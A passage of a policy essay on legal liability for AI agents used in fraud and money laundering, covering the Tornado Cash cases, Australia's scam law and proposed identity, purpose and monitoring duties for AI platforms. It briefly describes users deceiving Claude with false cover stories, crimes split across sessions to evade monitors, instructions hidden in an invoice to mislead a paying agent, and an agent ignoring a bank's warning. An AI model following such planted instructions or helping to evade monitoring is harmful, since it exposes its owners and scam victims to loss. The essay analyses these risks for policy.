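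Krook proposes strict liability for developers over systemic risks, similar to the rules for chemical companies that pollute waterways. He would also let courts infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. Australia's High Court took a similar approach in a 2024 case, *Productivity Partners*. This would help where knowledge is scattered among employees, as at TD Bank, where tellers recognised the laundering while managers refused to pay for better monitoring. A court could treat that refusal as evidence of the bank's state of mind without finding one person who both knew everything and made the decision.

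Krook rejects punishing the agents themselves, partly because punishing a whole model would affect every other customer.

### The criminal user

Krook calls it "straightforward" when a user directs an agent to commit a crime. The user has criminal intent and caused the act, so ordinary law already applies. It shouldn't matter how many agents or workers stand between the user and the victim. If a scammer has an agent book a courier, the scammer can't use the agent's or the courier's ignorance as a defence.

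The AI agent doesn't have to qualify as an innocent agent, since a court can treat it as a tool. Somebody who programs a machine to send fraudulent invoices commits fraud, just as somebody who mails them does. The user would therefore be the principal offender. Krook describes the user as an accessory or conspirator, but neither label fits well when the only other participant is software, because an accessory needs a guilty principal and a conspiracy in English law needs at least two people.

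The provider's record of the user's instructions may also be better evidence than a human helper's memory. Krook notes that a US court has already ordered an AI company to preserve chat logs.

A user's guilt is less certain when they order one crime and a worse one results. Krook, relying on an older case, *Chan Wing-siu*, says it depends on whether the user foresaw the worse crime as a possibility. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2016, in *R v Jogee*. Foresight is now evidence that somebody intended to help with a crime but isn't enough by itself, so English law leaves a somewhat wider gap in liability than Krook describes.

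A user who began innocently can become guilty later. If the owner of the pyramid scheme discovers what the agent has done and keeps the money, the laundering offences could apply, because the owner now knows where the money came from.

The opposing view is therefore right about the case that matters most here, where a dishonest user hides their purpose from an agent. The user is guilty, and the harder problem is finding them and proving their intent. Krook's gap concerns instead agents that commit crimes nobody asked for.

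### Rules for software without intentions

Krook cites *Lawless Agents* (2026), a working paper by Peter Wills and Noam Kolt, to support his remark that AI agents would already have broken many laws if they were human. An agent can do everything an offence forbids and still not be an offender, because the law does not recognise it as having a mind.

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggested a way round this in a 2024 essay, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*. They would judge the software's conduct by an objective standard, rather than look for intentions inside it, and hold the people and companies who use it responsible. They argue that nobody should get a lower standard of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. A business couldn't, for example, excuse its failure to query a payment by saying that its bookkeeper was a program. This approach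 works well for compensation, where negligence is often enough, but less well for laundering offences, because a person can be careless without knowing or suspecting anything.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose designing agents to refuse to act illegally, even when their users order them to. The law could give agents duties without giving them all the rights of a person. Krook describes how other liabilities might follow, such as a developer's duty to make agents law-following and a user's duty not to run illegal ones.

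Such an agent would be useful against a user who openly orders a crime. It would have refused to help the people in Anthropic's reports who stated their purpose. But it can apply the law only to the facts it has, so a false story would still mislead it.

### Tornado Cash and the sanctions

Prosecutions of the makers of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, have tested how far criminal law reaches people who build software that moves money without checking its origin. Anyone who links a cryptocurrency address to a person can see that person's payments on the public ledger. Tornado Cash is a "mixer", which lets users pay into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address without the ledger showing which deposit the money came from.

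The pools run on smart contracts, programs stored on the ledger that act automatically. According to *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a ruling of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, the developers launched the software in 2019 and gave up control of the pools in 2020. More than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that made at least 20 contracts permanent, after which nobody could alter the pools or switch them off.

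Some users had good reasons to want privacy. One plaintiff had donated to Ukraine's war effort and feared that Russian hackers would target him. But the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, also used the mixer. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, banning Americans from dealing with it. It alleged that the service had laundered more than $7 billion, including $455 million for Lazarus, according to Levin, McDonald and colleagues in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. Prosecutors later put the criminal money at more than $1 billion, so the $7 billion figure probably included a lot of lawful transactions.

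Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour. The sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block foreigners' "property". The court reasoned that property must be ownable, and that nobody could own the permanent contracts because nobody could control them or exclude others from using them. It also noted that the pools had kept working under the sanctions, so the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

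The Treasury argued that the contracts were at least a service. The judges thought the contracts were more like a tool used to provide a service, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Ending the Treasury Department's Regulatory Overreach on Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash*. They accepted that the result had real disadvantages and left it to Congress to change the law. The Treasury lifted all the sanctions in March 2025.

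The ruling covered only contracts that nobody could change, so it didn't establish that code can't be illegal. Willett contrasts those contracts with other parts of Tornado Cash that the developers could still disconnect. The court didn't consider whether the developers had committed a crime.

### Roman Storm's trial

Prosecutors had charged Roman Storm, one of the three founders, with conspiring to launder money, to run an unlicensed money transmitting business and to violate sanctions. After a four-week trial in New York, a jury convicted him in August 2025 on the money transmitting count. It couldn't agree on the other two counts, according to Willkie (2025).

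Before the trial, prosecutors dropped the part of the charge about failing to register the business and relied instead on a provision against transmitting money that the defendant knows to be criminal. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted Of Knowingly Transmitting Criminal Proceeds*, Storm personally knew of numerous cases in which criminals used the mixer, including one involving hundreds of millions of dollars stolen from Ronin, a network built for an online game. Storm continued to run the business after the FBI publicly blamed Lazarus for the theft. The founders took more than $12 million in profits and paid for important infrastructure, so prosecutors could present them as operators and not just programmers.

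Storm therefore differs from the unwitting intermediaries described so far. He couldn't tell from the software where each deposit had come from, but he had learned about particular thefts from other sources. The jury didn't explain its split, so it is risky to draw strong conclusions from the two undecided counts.

In April 2025, while Storm's case was under way, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told Justice Department prosecutors to stop using criminal cases to regulate digital assets (Cohen, Wible and colleagues, *DOJ Announces Policy Ending "Regulation by Prosecution" of Digital Assets*). His memo said the department would no longer target mixers for "the acts of their end users" or for unwitting violations of regulations, with some exceptions (Bloomberg Law, *DOJ's New Crypto Crime Guidance Muddies the Prosecutorial Waters*). Storm's prosecutors reviewed the case and told the court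 it was consistent with "the letter and spirit" of the memo (Steptoe, *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case*).

Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's Criminal Division, said that "writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". WilmerHale's *DOJ Signals Approach to Digital Assets* (2025) notes that the department still intended to pursue people who knew they were handling criminal proceeds. According to Mondaq, the assurance covers tools that are truly decentralised, do nothing except connect users directly, and give no third party control over users' assets.

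Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency users' rights, objected that this was only a policy of prosecutorial discretion. He warned that it leaves the department plenty of room to find other ways of criminalising published code (quoted in The Rage). He is right that a later administration could reverse it. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm, told the court that upholding his conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code somebody later misuses (Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*). That seems exaggerated, because the prosecution depended heavily on Storm's knowledge and his continuing role in the business.

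Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient, and she heard arguments in April 2026 without ruling, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*. Prosecutors wanted to retry the two undecided counts in October. In August, Failla postponed the retrial to 26 April 2027 because the motion was still pending, as The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports. Storm faces up to five years in prison on the existing conviction. Congress has considered protecting developers. The House passed a broader cryptocurrency bill, the CLARITY Act, in July 2025, and in February 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill to shield developers from prosecution.

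A Dutch court convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024, and he appealed. In September 2026, a US appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated an older mixer called Bitcoin Fog. His appeal concerned where the trial took place and whether forensic evidence reliably linked him to the service, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, so the ruling doesn't settle what developers of uncontrollable software may do.

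### What the provider of an agent can see

Most commercial AI agents are hosted, meaning the model runs on computers its provider controls. The provider can usually see users' requests and close their accounts. Anthropic did both when it discovered that spies were using Claude. The Fifth Circuit treated the Tornado Cash pools differently mainly because nobody could control them, and that reason doesn't apply to a hosted agent.

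The comparison works better for software that its maker no longer controls. The developer of an open model can't normally see what somebody does with a downloaded copy. Marino and Juels describe a more extreme possibility, in which the agent runs on a decentralised network. If it created a fraudulent smart contract, nobody could, even in principle, take down the agent or the contract.

Control alone doesn't make a provider guilty, however. A company may be able to read a request without having done so, and knowing that some customers are criminals isn't the same as knowing about a particular crime. A provider would face a much greater risk of criminal liability if a bank or the police told it that a named account was forwarding stolen money and it continued to serve that account. Deliberately avoiding such reports could count as wilful blindness.

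### When a general service aids a wrong

The US Supreme Court considered how much a general service must know in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism. They argued that the companies knew for years that the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, did too little to remove it, and recommended its material to users.

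The Court unanimously rejected the claim. To be liable for aiding a wrong, a person must consciously and culpably take part in it and help it succeed. The companies had offered the Islamic State the same services they offered everyone else, and their recommendation systems matched material with users whatever its content. The relatives had shown almost no connection between those services and the nightclub attack. *Taamneh* was a civil case, but the justices drew on the criminal law of aiding and abetting.

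They contrasted the companies with Linda Hamilton, the defendant in *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Her partner burgled houses for years and killed a man during one burglary. Hamilton wasn't there and said she hadn't known about the crimes, but she had typed letters and kept accounts for the sale of the stolen goods. The court didn't believe she could have done this for so long without knowing that something illegal was going on, and held her liable for the death.

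An AI platform that answers millions of ordinary requests looks more like Twitter. An agent that keeps one customer's accounts for months does work much closer to Hamilton's, and it acts on instructions rather than just carrying messages. But Hamilton was liable because of what she knew as well as what she did. If nothing in the accounts revealed the crime and nobody warned the platform, the platform would have a good defence under *Taamneh*.

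The Court also treated the companies' failure to remove Islamic State users as inaction, and said the relatives had identified no legal duty to cut off such users. It left open that a company could be liable if it provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous. A legislature can create a duty to act, and a company that ignored it could then face penalties even if it had not knowingly helped anyone commit a crime.

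## Australia's scam law and other duties beyond banks

The relatives in *Taamneh* could not point to a law requiring Twitter, Facebook or Google to remove the Islamic State's accounts. Australia now has such a law for scams, the Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025, which requires banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms to take reasonable steps against scams that use their services. A social network could therefore have to compensate a victim for a payment it never handled, even if it didn't know about that particular scam.

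### Whom the law covers

The Act took effect in February 2025 but applied to nobody until the government chose which industries to cover. In May 2026 it designated banks, telecoms companies that carry ordinary calls and text messages, and platforms that offer social media, instant messaging or internet search. Smaller platforms are exempt. Treasury, Australia's finance ministry, proposed in its *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026) to cover only platforms that have at least 200,000 Australian users in an average month and belong to a group with worldwide revenue above A$1 billion.

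Whether the law covers a service also depends on the service's main purpose. Treasury's *Explanatory Statement* (2025), which accompanied an earlier draft of the designation, treats the chat function in a dating or ride-hailing app as incidental, so it doesn't bring the app under the law. Email and online marketplaces aren't covered either. On this reading, the law wouldn't apply to services like the app that sent Hall to Brock's house, the dating apps that Claude helped to run, or RentAHuman.

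Consumer groups want the law to exclude fewer services. Consumer Action Law Centre's *Scam prevention laws must plug the gaps and guarantee fair compensation* proposes adding email, marketplaces, dating apps, app stores and job boards, among others. Job boards matter especially for money mules, since fake employers recruited both Linda and Josh. The banks' trade association has also asked the government to include dating apps and cryptocurrency platforms, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

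### What "reasonable steps" means

The Act has six principles: governance, prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond. Under the governance principle, a firm needs written anti-scam policies that a senior officer certifies every year. Under the respond principle, it needs a way for customers to report scams and make complaints.

The duties to detect, report and disrupt depend on "actionable scam intelligence". A firm has this once there are reasonable grounds for it to suspect that something on its service is a scam. It must then investigate, find out which customers the scam may have affected, and try to stop it. The threshold is close to the "reason to suspect" that obliges an American bank to file a suspicious activity report. American banks file those reports in confidence and often hear nothing more, whereas Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, will be able to pass scam intelligence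 to other firms. If a platform found a fraudster's account number in a message, for example, the bank that held the account could learn of it.

A firm hasn't necessarily broken the law when a scam gets through. Each industry will have its own code, and compliance with that code is the "primary factor" in judging a firm's steps against scams, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). The codes set only a minimum, so a large bank or a particularly risky service may have to do more. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to A$50 million each, and victims can sue for damages.

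### From an advertisement to a bank transfer

Suppose a retired teacher in Perth sees an advertisement on a social network for an investment fund that doesn't exist. She leaves her phone number, receives a text message from a supposed adviser and transfers A$8,000 to a money mule's account at another bank. The draft codes of May 2026, which Gilbert + Tobin describes, give each firm involved a different role in preventing such a scam.

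Before publishing the advertisement, the social network would have to verify who the advertiser is, check its business number and review the advertisement for signs of a scam. If the network later suspected a scam, it would have to stop showing the advertisement while it investigated. If it confirmed the scam, it would have to remove the advertisement, block similar ones and ban the people responsible.

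The telecoms company that supplied the adviser's number would have to verify its customer's identity and automatically filter texts for known scam numbers and links. If the adviser used a large internet messaging service instead, that service would have to monitor for suspicious behaviour, but it wouldn't have to decrypt messages. The law would not cover an email.

For the transfer, the teacher's bank would have to check the recipient's name against the account number, warn her if the payment looked risky, and take proportionate steps to limit it. If it came to believe the payment was part of a scam, it would have to ask the mule's bank to return the money. The mule's bank would have to help with the recall, monitor the mule's account and be able to block it.

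The mule's bank would owe these duties to the teacher even though she isn't its customer. Treasury explains that a scam victim counts as a consumer of both the sending and the receiving bank. Anti-money-laundering rules also require banks to watch for mules, but banks report them to the authorities, and the report doesn't give the victim a claim.

The teacher could complain to any of the firms. Under the draft rules, that firm would have 21 days to give her a signed statement on whether it had met its obligations, according to Treasury's *Explanatory Statement* (2026). She wouldn't have to work out what went wrong inside a company whose records she can't see.

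The government proposes that firms that broke their obligations should normally share the loss equally. If the social network hadn't checked the advertiser and the mule's bank hadn't monitored the account, each would pay A$4,000. If only the social network had failed, it would pay the full A$8,000. If every firm had taken reasonable steps, the teacher would probably bear the loss herself. HSF Kramer notes that the guidelines for dividing losses won't take account of firms the law doesn't cover. If the adviser had met her on a dating app, for example, the app's failings wouldn't reduce anyone else's share.

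Smaller losses would follow a simpler route. The government proposes that firms automatically repay verified losses below A$3,000, without a full investigation.

### What was in force by late 2026

Most of these duties did not yet apply to firms. The Act, the designation and a short set of rules that the government registered on 31 August were in force. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework) Rules 2026* (2026) contains the size tests and exemptions but omits the draft's provisions on the statements firms would have to give complainants. Firms also had to join the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), a free dispute service, by 1 September.

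Most of the obligations begin on 31 March 2027, and the duty to report intelligence should follow by the end of that year. In August, ASIC, the regulator responsible for banks, described the codes as still in development (*Scams Prevention Framework*). AFCA will hear complaints under the new law from 31 March, but its rules for those cases weren't final in late October (Martin, 2026, *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*).

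Australian banks already face some consequences under older powers. Since March 2026, AFCA has been able to examine the bank that received a victim's money, including its handling of mule accounts. Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* reports that ASIC has also obtained an A$35 million penalty from a retail bank for failings in scam prevention.

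### Singapore's fixed order and the EU's claim against platforms

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began in December 2024, assigns the whole loss to one party, in a fixed order. If the bank failed in any of its listed duties, such as sending alerts about outgoing payments, it pays everything. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company failed in its own, for example by not filtering a malicious link, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

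A fixed order is easy to apply because nobody has to decide whose failure mattered more. But a telecoms company pays nothing whenever the bank has also failed, so it has less financial reason to improve than it would under an equal split. The framework also covers only phishing, in which someone obtains a customer's login details through a fake website or message and makes payments without permission. The teacher in Perth made the transfer herself, so a Singaporean in her position would receive no compensation under it.

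Singapore has separate rules for online services. Seven messaging and conferencing services, including WhatsApp and Telegram, must make it harder for strangers to contact users and prevent accounts from impersonating officials, according to AsiaOne's *Combatting scams* (2026). These prevention duties don't add the services to the order for sharing losses.

In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on new payment services rules, which will apply only after a transition period. A bank would have to refund a customer tricked by a fraudster posing as that bank, provided the customer reported the fraud. The customer would deal only with the bank, which could then recover the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. A platform that nobody had told about the content would owe nothing under this provision, whereas the Australian law also expects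 platforms to look for scams themselves.

### Objections and early figures

Firms that risk a fine for missing a scam may block too much. An Australian bank that freezes an honest customer's account could leave rent or wages unpaid, and a platform could take down a small business's advertisements. The draft codes are meant to limit this by requiring firms to act proportionately and, where practicable, to reverse a block promptly once they find there was no scam. Gilbert + Tobin says the codes don't explain what is proportionate in common situations. British banks' readiness to close accounts suggests excessive blocking is a real danger, and reversing a block won't always undo the harm.

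Other standards are vague too. One duty begins when a firm "suspects" a scam, another when it "reasonably suspects" one, and a third when it "reasonably believes" there is one. Compliance departments have good reason to want clearer thresholds, but if the rule were precise, such as a fixed payment limit, scammers would know what to stay below.

The A$3,000 proposal has caused the most argument. Critics fear it will make customers less careful and lead scammers to aim for many small losses. Stephen Jones, a former minister, had warned that general reimbursement would make scams seem "a victimless crime because the bank will always pay". Unlike the British scheme, the proposal has no exception for gross negligence, although Treasury asked whether firms should be able to deduct a customer contribution from the reimbursement. Fraudsters might also claim for losses that never happened, depending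 on how firms verify claims.

Daniel Mulino, the minister responsible, accepts the risk exists but thinks it is manageable for very small payments. He argues that without automatic repayment, tens of thousands of minor cases would overwhelm the dispute system. Stephanie Tonkin of the Consumer Action Law Centre wants a higher limit for the same reason. The median reported loss was A$400 in 2025, so automatic repayment would settle most complaints but cover a much smaller share of the money lost.

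The evidence that reimbursement attracts scammers is suggestive at best. Gilbert + Tobin points to the Netherlands, where losses from bank impersonation nearly doubled in the first year of widespread voluntary refunds. But some of that rise could have come from victims reporting losses because they could now get refunds, or from growth in this type of scam that would have happened anyway.

Firms also object to the cost. Simon Birmingham, who heads the Australian Banking Association, wants compensation only where a firm has broken its code, because otherwise the law would "simply shuffle losses around the economy". That is a fair criticism of automatic repayment, which could make a firm pay for a scam it had done its best to stop. Gilbert + Tobin argues that making firms pay equal shares gives them too little reason to improve. This argument is weaker for losses above A$3,000, where a firm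 that met its obligations would pay nothing.

Loss figures can't yet settle these questions. Australians lost A$3.1 billion to scams in 2022, about A$2 billion in 2024 and A$2.18 billion in 2025. Losses fell before the Act, while industry was taking voluntary measures, and rose again before the Act's main duties began. In the first four months of 2026, people reported A$94.5 million in losses to Scamwatch, the ACCC's reporting service, according to Information Age's *Scammed?*. That figure covers only one reporting channel and can't be compared directly with the annual totals. Martin reports that scam complaints to AFCA rose 12% to 6,706 in the year to June 2026, but the increase could reflect more scams or just more people knowing where to complain.

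### Do these laws cover AI agents?

None of these laws clearly covers a company just for offering an AI agent. In Australia, the closest category is internet search. In its 2025 explanation, Treasury included search engines that use generative AI but said the category isn't meant to include "dedicated generative AI chatbot services" that can search the web. The final designation, published on the Federal Register of Legislation as the *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026* (2026), uses "internet search service" instead of the draft's "internet search engine service". The new phrase sounds broader, but that alone doesn't show that the government changed its mind about chatbots.

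The distinction could produce odd results. In Britain, copycat shops like those in ChatGPT's answers were getting hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations, according to National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*. If the same thing happened in Australia, a large search engine whose AI summary recommended such a shop would have duties under the law but, on Treasury's reading, a chatbot that gave the same recommendation would not.

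An agent that books a courier or forwards a payment fits the designated categories less closely than a chatbot that searches. The company behind the agent isn't a bank or a telecoms company, and the agent isn't a social network. The user's bank would still owe its usual duties on the payment. In the false invoice case, the bank's name check might show that the account didn't belong to the supplier, but this would help only if the agent didn't ignore the warning.

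Australia's definition of a scam may cover cases where an AI agent is deceived better than the British one does. It includes a "direct or indirect" attempt to engage a consumer through deception, and small businesses count as consumers. A fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice is arguably making an indirect attempt to deceive the agent's owner. A bank could reply that this is closer to hacking, because the owner never saw the text.

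AI companies could also acquire duties through their customers. The draft codes would require banks and platforms to ensure that their outside suppliers act consistently with the duty to prevent scams. A bank that bought an agent to deal with its customers would therefore probably write anti-scam requirements into the contract. Those requirements wouldn't cover an agent that a criminal had rented directly.

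Singapore's loss-sharing framework covers only financial institutions and telecoms companies. Singapore's online codes apply to designated messaging, e-commerce and social media services, which the Singapore Police Force lists by name in *Codes of Practice for Scams and Malicious Cyber Activity Offence Group*. An AI agent doesn't fit any of these groups.

EU law is less certain. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is both a search engine and an online platform under the EU's Digital Services Act, partly because it stores custom versions that users create. If courts accepted this and applied it to the payment rules, OpenAI might owe a bank money for leaving up a custom chatbot that it knew was fraudulent. But an online platform in EU law distributes users' content to the public, which an agent doesn't do when it pays one customer's invoice.

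British law more readily covers chatbots. *AI chatbots and online regulation*, from the communications regulator Ofcom, explains that a chatbot that lets people search several websites or databases can count as a search service under the Online Safety Act. Anadolu Agency's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams* reports that Ofcom has also proposed a code on fraudulent advertising, under which it would expect technology firms to test AI tools for weaknesses that criminals could exploit. The proposal mainly concerns scam advertisements on social media, not agents that carry out tasks for users.

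Australia could apply its scam law to AI agents without passing another Act, because the minister can designate further industries. Some businesses consider this power too open-ended. DECA (2026), which represents digital asset companies, wants the government to consult its industry separately and weigh the costs and benefits before extending the law to it. AI companies would presumably ask for the same.

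## What duties AI platforms could bear

None of the scam laws clearly requires an AI platform to look for a criminal purpose behind its customers' requests, as banks must. Most proposals for such duties borrow from banking. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes two ways to adapt customer due diligence. Companies that rent out computing power could check the developers who train models on it, or AI companies could check the people who use their models. Only checks on users would cover someone who uses an agent to send a courier to a pensioner's house.

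### Identifying the customer

AI platforms could have a duty to verify a person's identity before letting them use an agent, and to find out who owns or controls a company before letting it use one.

In the most detailed proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) want the US government to make cloud companies identify any customer who rents enough chips to train one of the most powerful models. The cloud company would collect the customer's registration details and the names of its directors and real owners, and check them against government registers. Egan and Heim suggest setting the initial threshold at roughly the computing power used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. Running a finished agent takes a tiny fraction of that, so the scheme wouldn't affect a fraudster who uses one.

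In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would require cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records, according to the law firm Baker Botts. They would also have to report foreigners who train large models that could be used in cyber attacks. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security noted that other industries already have similar requirements. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. US sanctions law bans American companies from serving people on the Treasury's blocked list, but it doesn't impose a general duty to verify every user's identity.

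AI companies have begun to verify the identity of some customers. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to show a government photo ID, and sometimes take a live selfie, to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. If Anthropic detects signs that somebody is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can demand identification and ban accounts that don't provide it. OpenAI requires organisations to verify their identity before using its latest models, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's check focuses on the organisation rather than each user.

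That gap matters most when the customer is a reseller. Anthropic found one account that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An identity check would at best have revealed the reseller. Banks handle the same problem in correspondent banking by examining the other bank's controls. Similarly, a platform could require authorised resellers to identify their own customers. But this relay was unauthorised, and its operator had opened the account with a randomly generated email address.

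Stolen access is an even harder problem. A business's software connects to a model with an API key, a secret code that works much like a password. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign against European parties and media using only stolen keys. The activity appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners, so checking those owners more carefully at sign-up would have made no difference. The platform would have had to notice that a customer's behaviour had changed.

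Identity checks also burden honest users. TechRadar reported that some Claude users worried about what would happen to their data. Anthropic says that its partner Persona holds the documents and that it doesn't train models on them. Anthropic doesn't accept temporary paper IDs, which may be the only ID a new arrival to a country has. Requiring checks on every platform for every task would exclude some honest people and still miss mules like Claire. Checks are easier to justify when there is already a specific reason for concern.

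### Learning the purpose

Egan and Heim also propose that cloud companies ask customers what they want the computing power for, then look for use that doesn't match. If a customer said it would run a finished model but the chips were arranged as if for training a new one, the company could ask why. It could detect the mismatch from the order and the hours billed, without reading any of the customer's data. Egan and Heim acknowledge that the customer's statement is difficult to verify.

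An AI platform could do something similar with businesses. If a company signs up for an agent to do bookkeeping and the agent starts booking couriers to private homes, the platform could notice the mismatch without knowing that it was fraud. The comparison works less well for individuals, because people buy a general assistant so that they can ask it for anything.

OpenAI goes further with security specialists. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak Access, to give them capabilities that it restricts for everyone else. It later added more tiers for people willing to authenticate themselves as defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals must pass a government ID check and, since September, sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys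 for trusted cyber access* reports.

Such a check would have hindered the spies who told Claude they were testing their clients' defences, because they would have had to convince the company as well as the model. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology. Its filters can't reliably tell whether a highly technical request comes from a vaccine researcher or a weapons programme, so it considers trusted-user programmes the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

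This approach relies on customers being able to prove that they belong to a particular profession. Nobody needs a credential to have a package collected or an invoice paid, so for such errands the platform would mostly have to trust what the customer says.

### Monitoring across sessions

Monitors are much better at detecting a task split across several requests when they can read all the requests together. A duty to monitor would therefore mean linking a customer's sessions across all the accounts that person controls before judging them.

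Anthropic already uses metadata, such as how accounts connect to its service, to find accounts that belong to the same network, and tries to trace them to one organisation. It has also connected 29 accounts to a single person in Bangladesh who was producing fake news. The law requires little of this for ordinary crime. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments to impose a general monitoring duty on services that carry or store users' content, although it isn't settled how far this protects an AI agent.

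Resellers interfere with monitoring as well as identity checks. If a dozen strangers share an account, a monitor that checks their requests together may flag unrelated requests as a criminal scheme, or miss one person's real scheme among everyone else's requests.

Some business customers also use services with zero data retention, which don't store their requests or the answers. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can later review it alongside the others. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but one platform used such a service to hide what virologists were asking Claude. The platform gave them covert access from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

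Linking sessions reduces every user's privacy, since a platform can't link only guilty users' sessions. The platform could limit this loss by keeping a running risk score with brief reasons and deleting the conversations. Its investigators would then have less evidence for judging whether an alert was right.

### What a million sessions would produce

Suppose a platform runs a million agent sessions, and 100 of them are part of a crime. Its monitor detects 93% of the criminal sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones:

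- True alerts: 0.93 × 100 = 93
- False alerts: 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alert in a hundred concerns a crime. At ten minutes per alert, staff need about 1,700 hours to review them all. A false alarm rate of 10%, the limit Pramod and colleagues allowed in their tests, would produce about 100,000 false alerts. For half of the alerts to concern a crime, the monitor could flag only about one honest session in 11,000.

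These rates are assumptions. Nobody knows what share of agent sessions is criminal, and a monitor would probably detect fewer than 93% if the pieces of a crime were spread over several accounts.

A second review of the alerts could help. This example assumes that it would confirm 90% of the genuine alerts and 5% of the false ones. The platform could also monitor only sessions in which an agent pays or hires somebody, assumed here to number 50,000 and contain 80 of the 100 crimes.

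| What the platform monitors | Crimes flagged | False alerts left | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 93 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| All sessions, with a second review | 84 | 500 | 14% |
| Only sessions that pay or hire | 74 | 499 | 13% |
| Only sessions that pay or hire, with a second review | 67 | 25 | 73% |

Adding a second review and narrowing the scope improve the alerts by about the same amount. With a second review of all sessions, a person or an automated system still has to examine 10,092 alerts. Narrowing the scope cuts that to about 570, but the platform then misses 20 crimes that fall outside it.

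The 5% figure is also optimistic for some cases, because a reviewer who rereads the same courier booking has no more evidence than the monitor had. The second review would need new evidence, such as the account's history, a complaint from a bank or the customer's answer to a question.

The harm from the remaining errors depends on what the platform does next. Asking 500 honest customers a question does little harm, but closing their accounts or reporting them to the police would do far more.

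### Reporting suspicion

Banks report suspicion of ordinary crime. The reporting laws that apply to AI companies are mostly about disasters.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, they must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The law focuses mainly on catastrophic risk, defined as risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, according to the statute's text on CounselStack.

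According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain these reports through records requests, and companies may redact trade secrets even from the versions legislators receive. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences a report will have.

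New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but victims can't sue under the law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law puts its new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

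The EU AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health and serious harm to property, so a very large fraud might qualify. A £900 payment on a false invoice almost certainly wouldn't, and booking one courier almost certainly wouldn't qualify under any of these laws.

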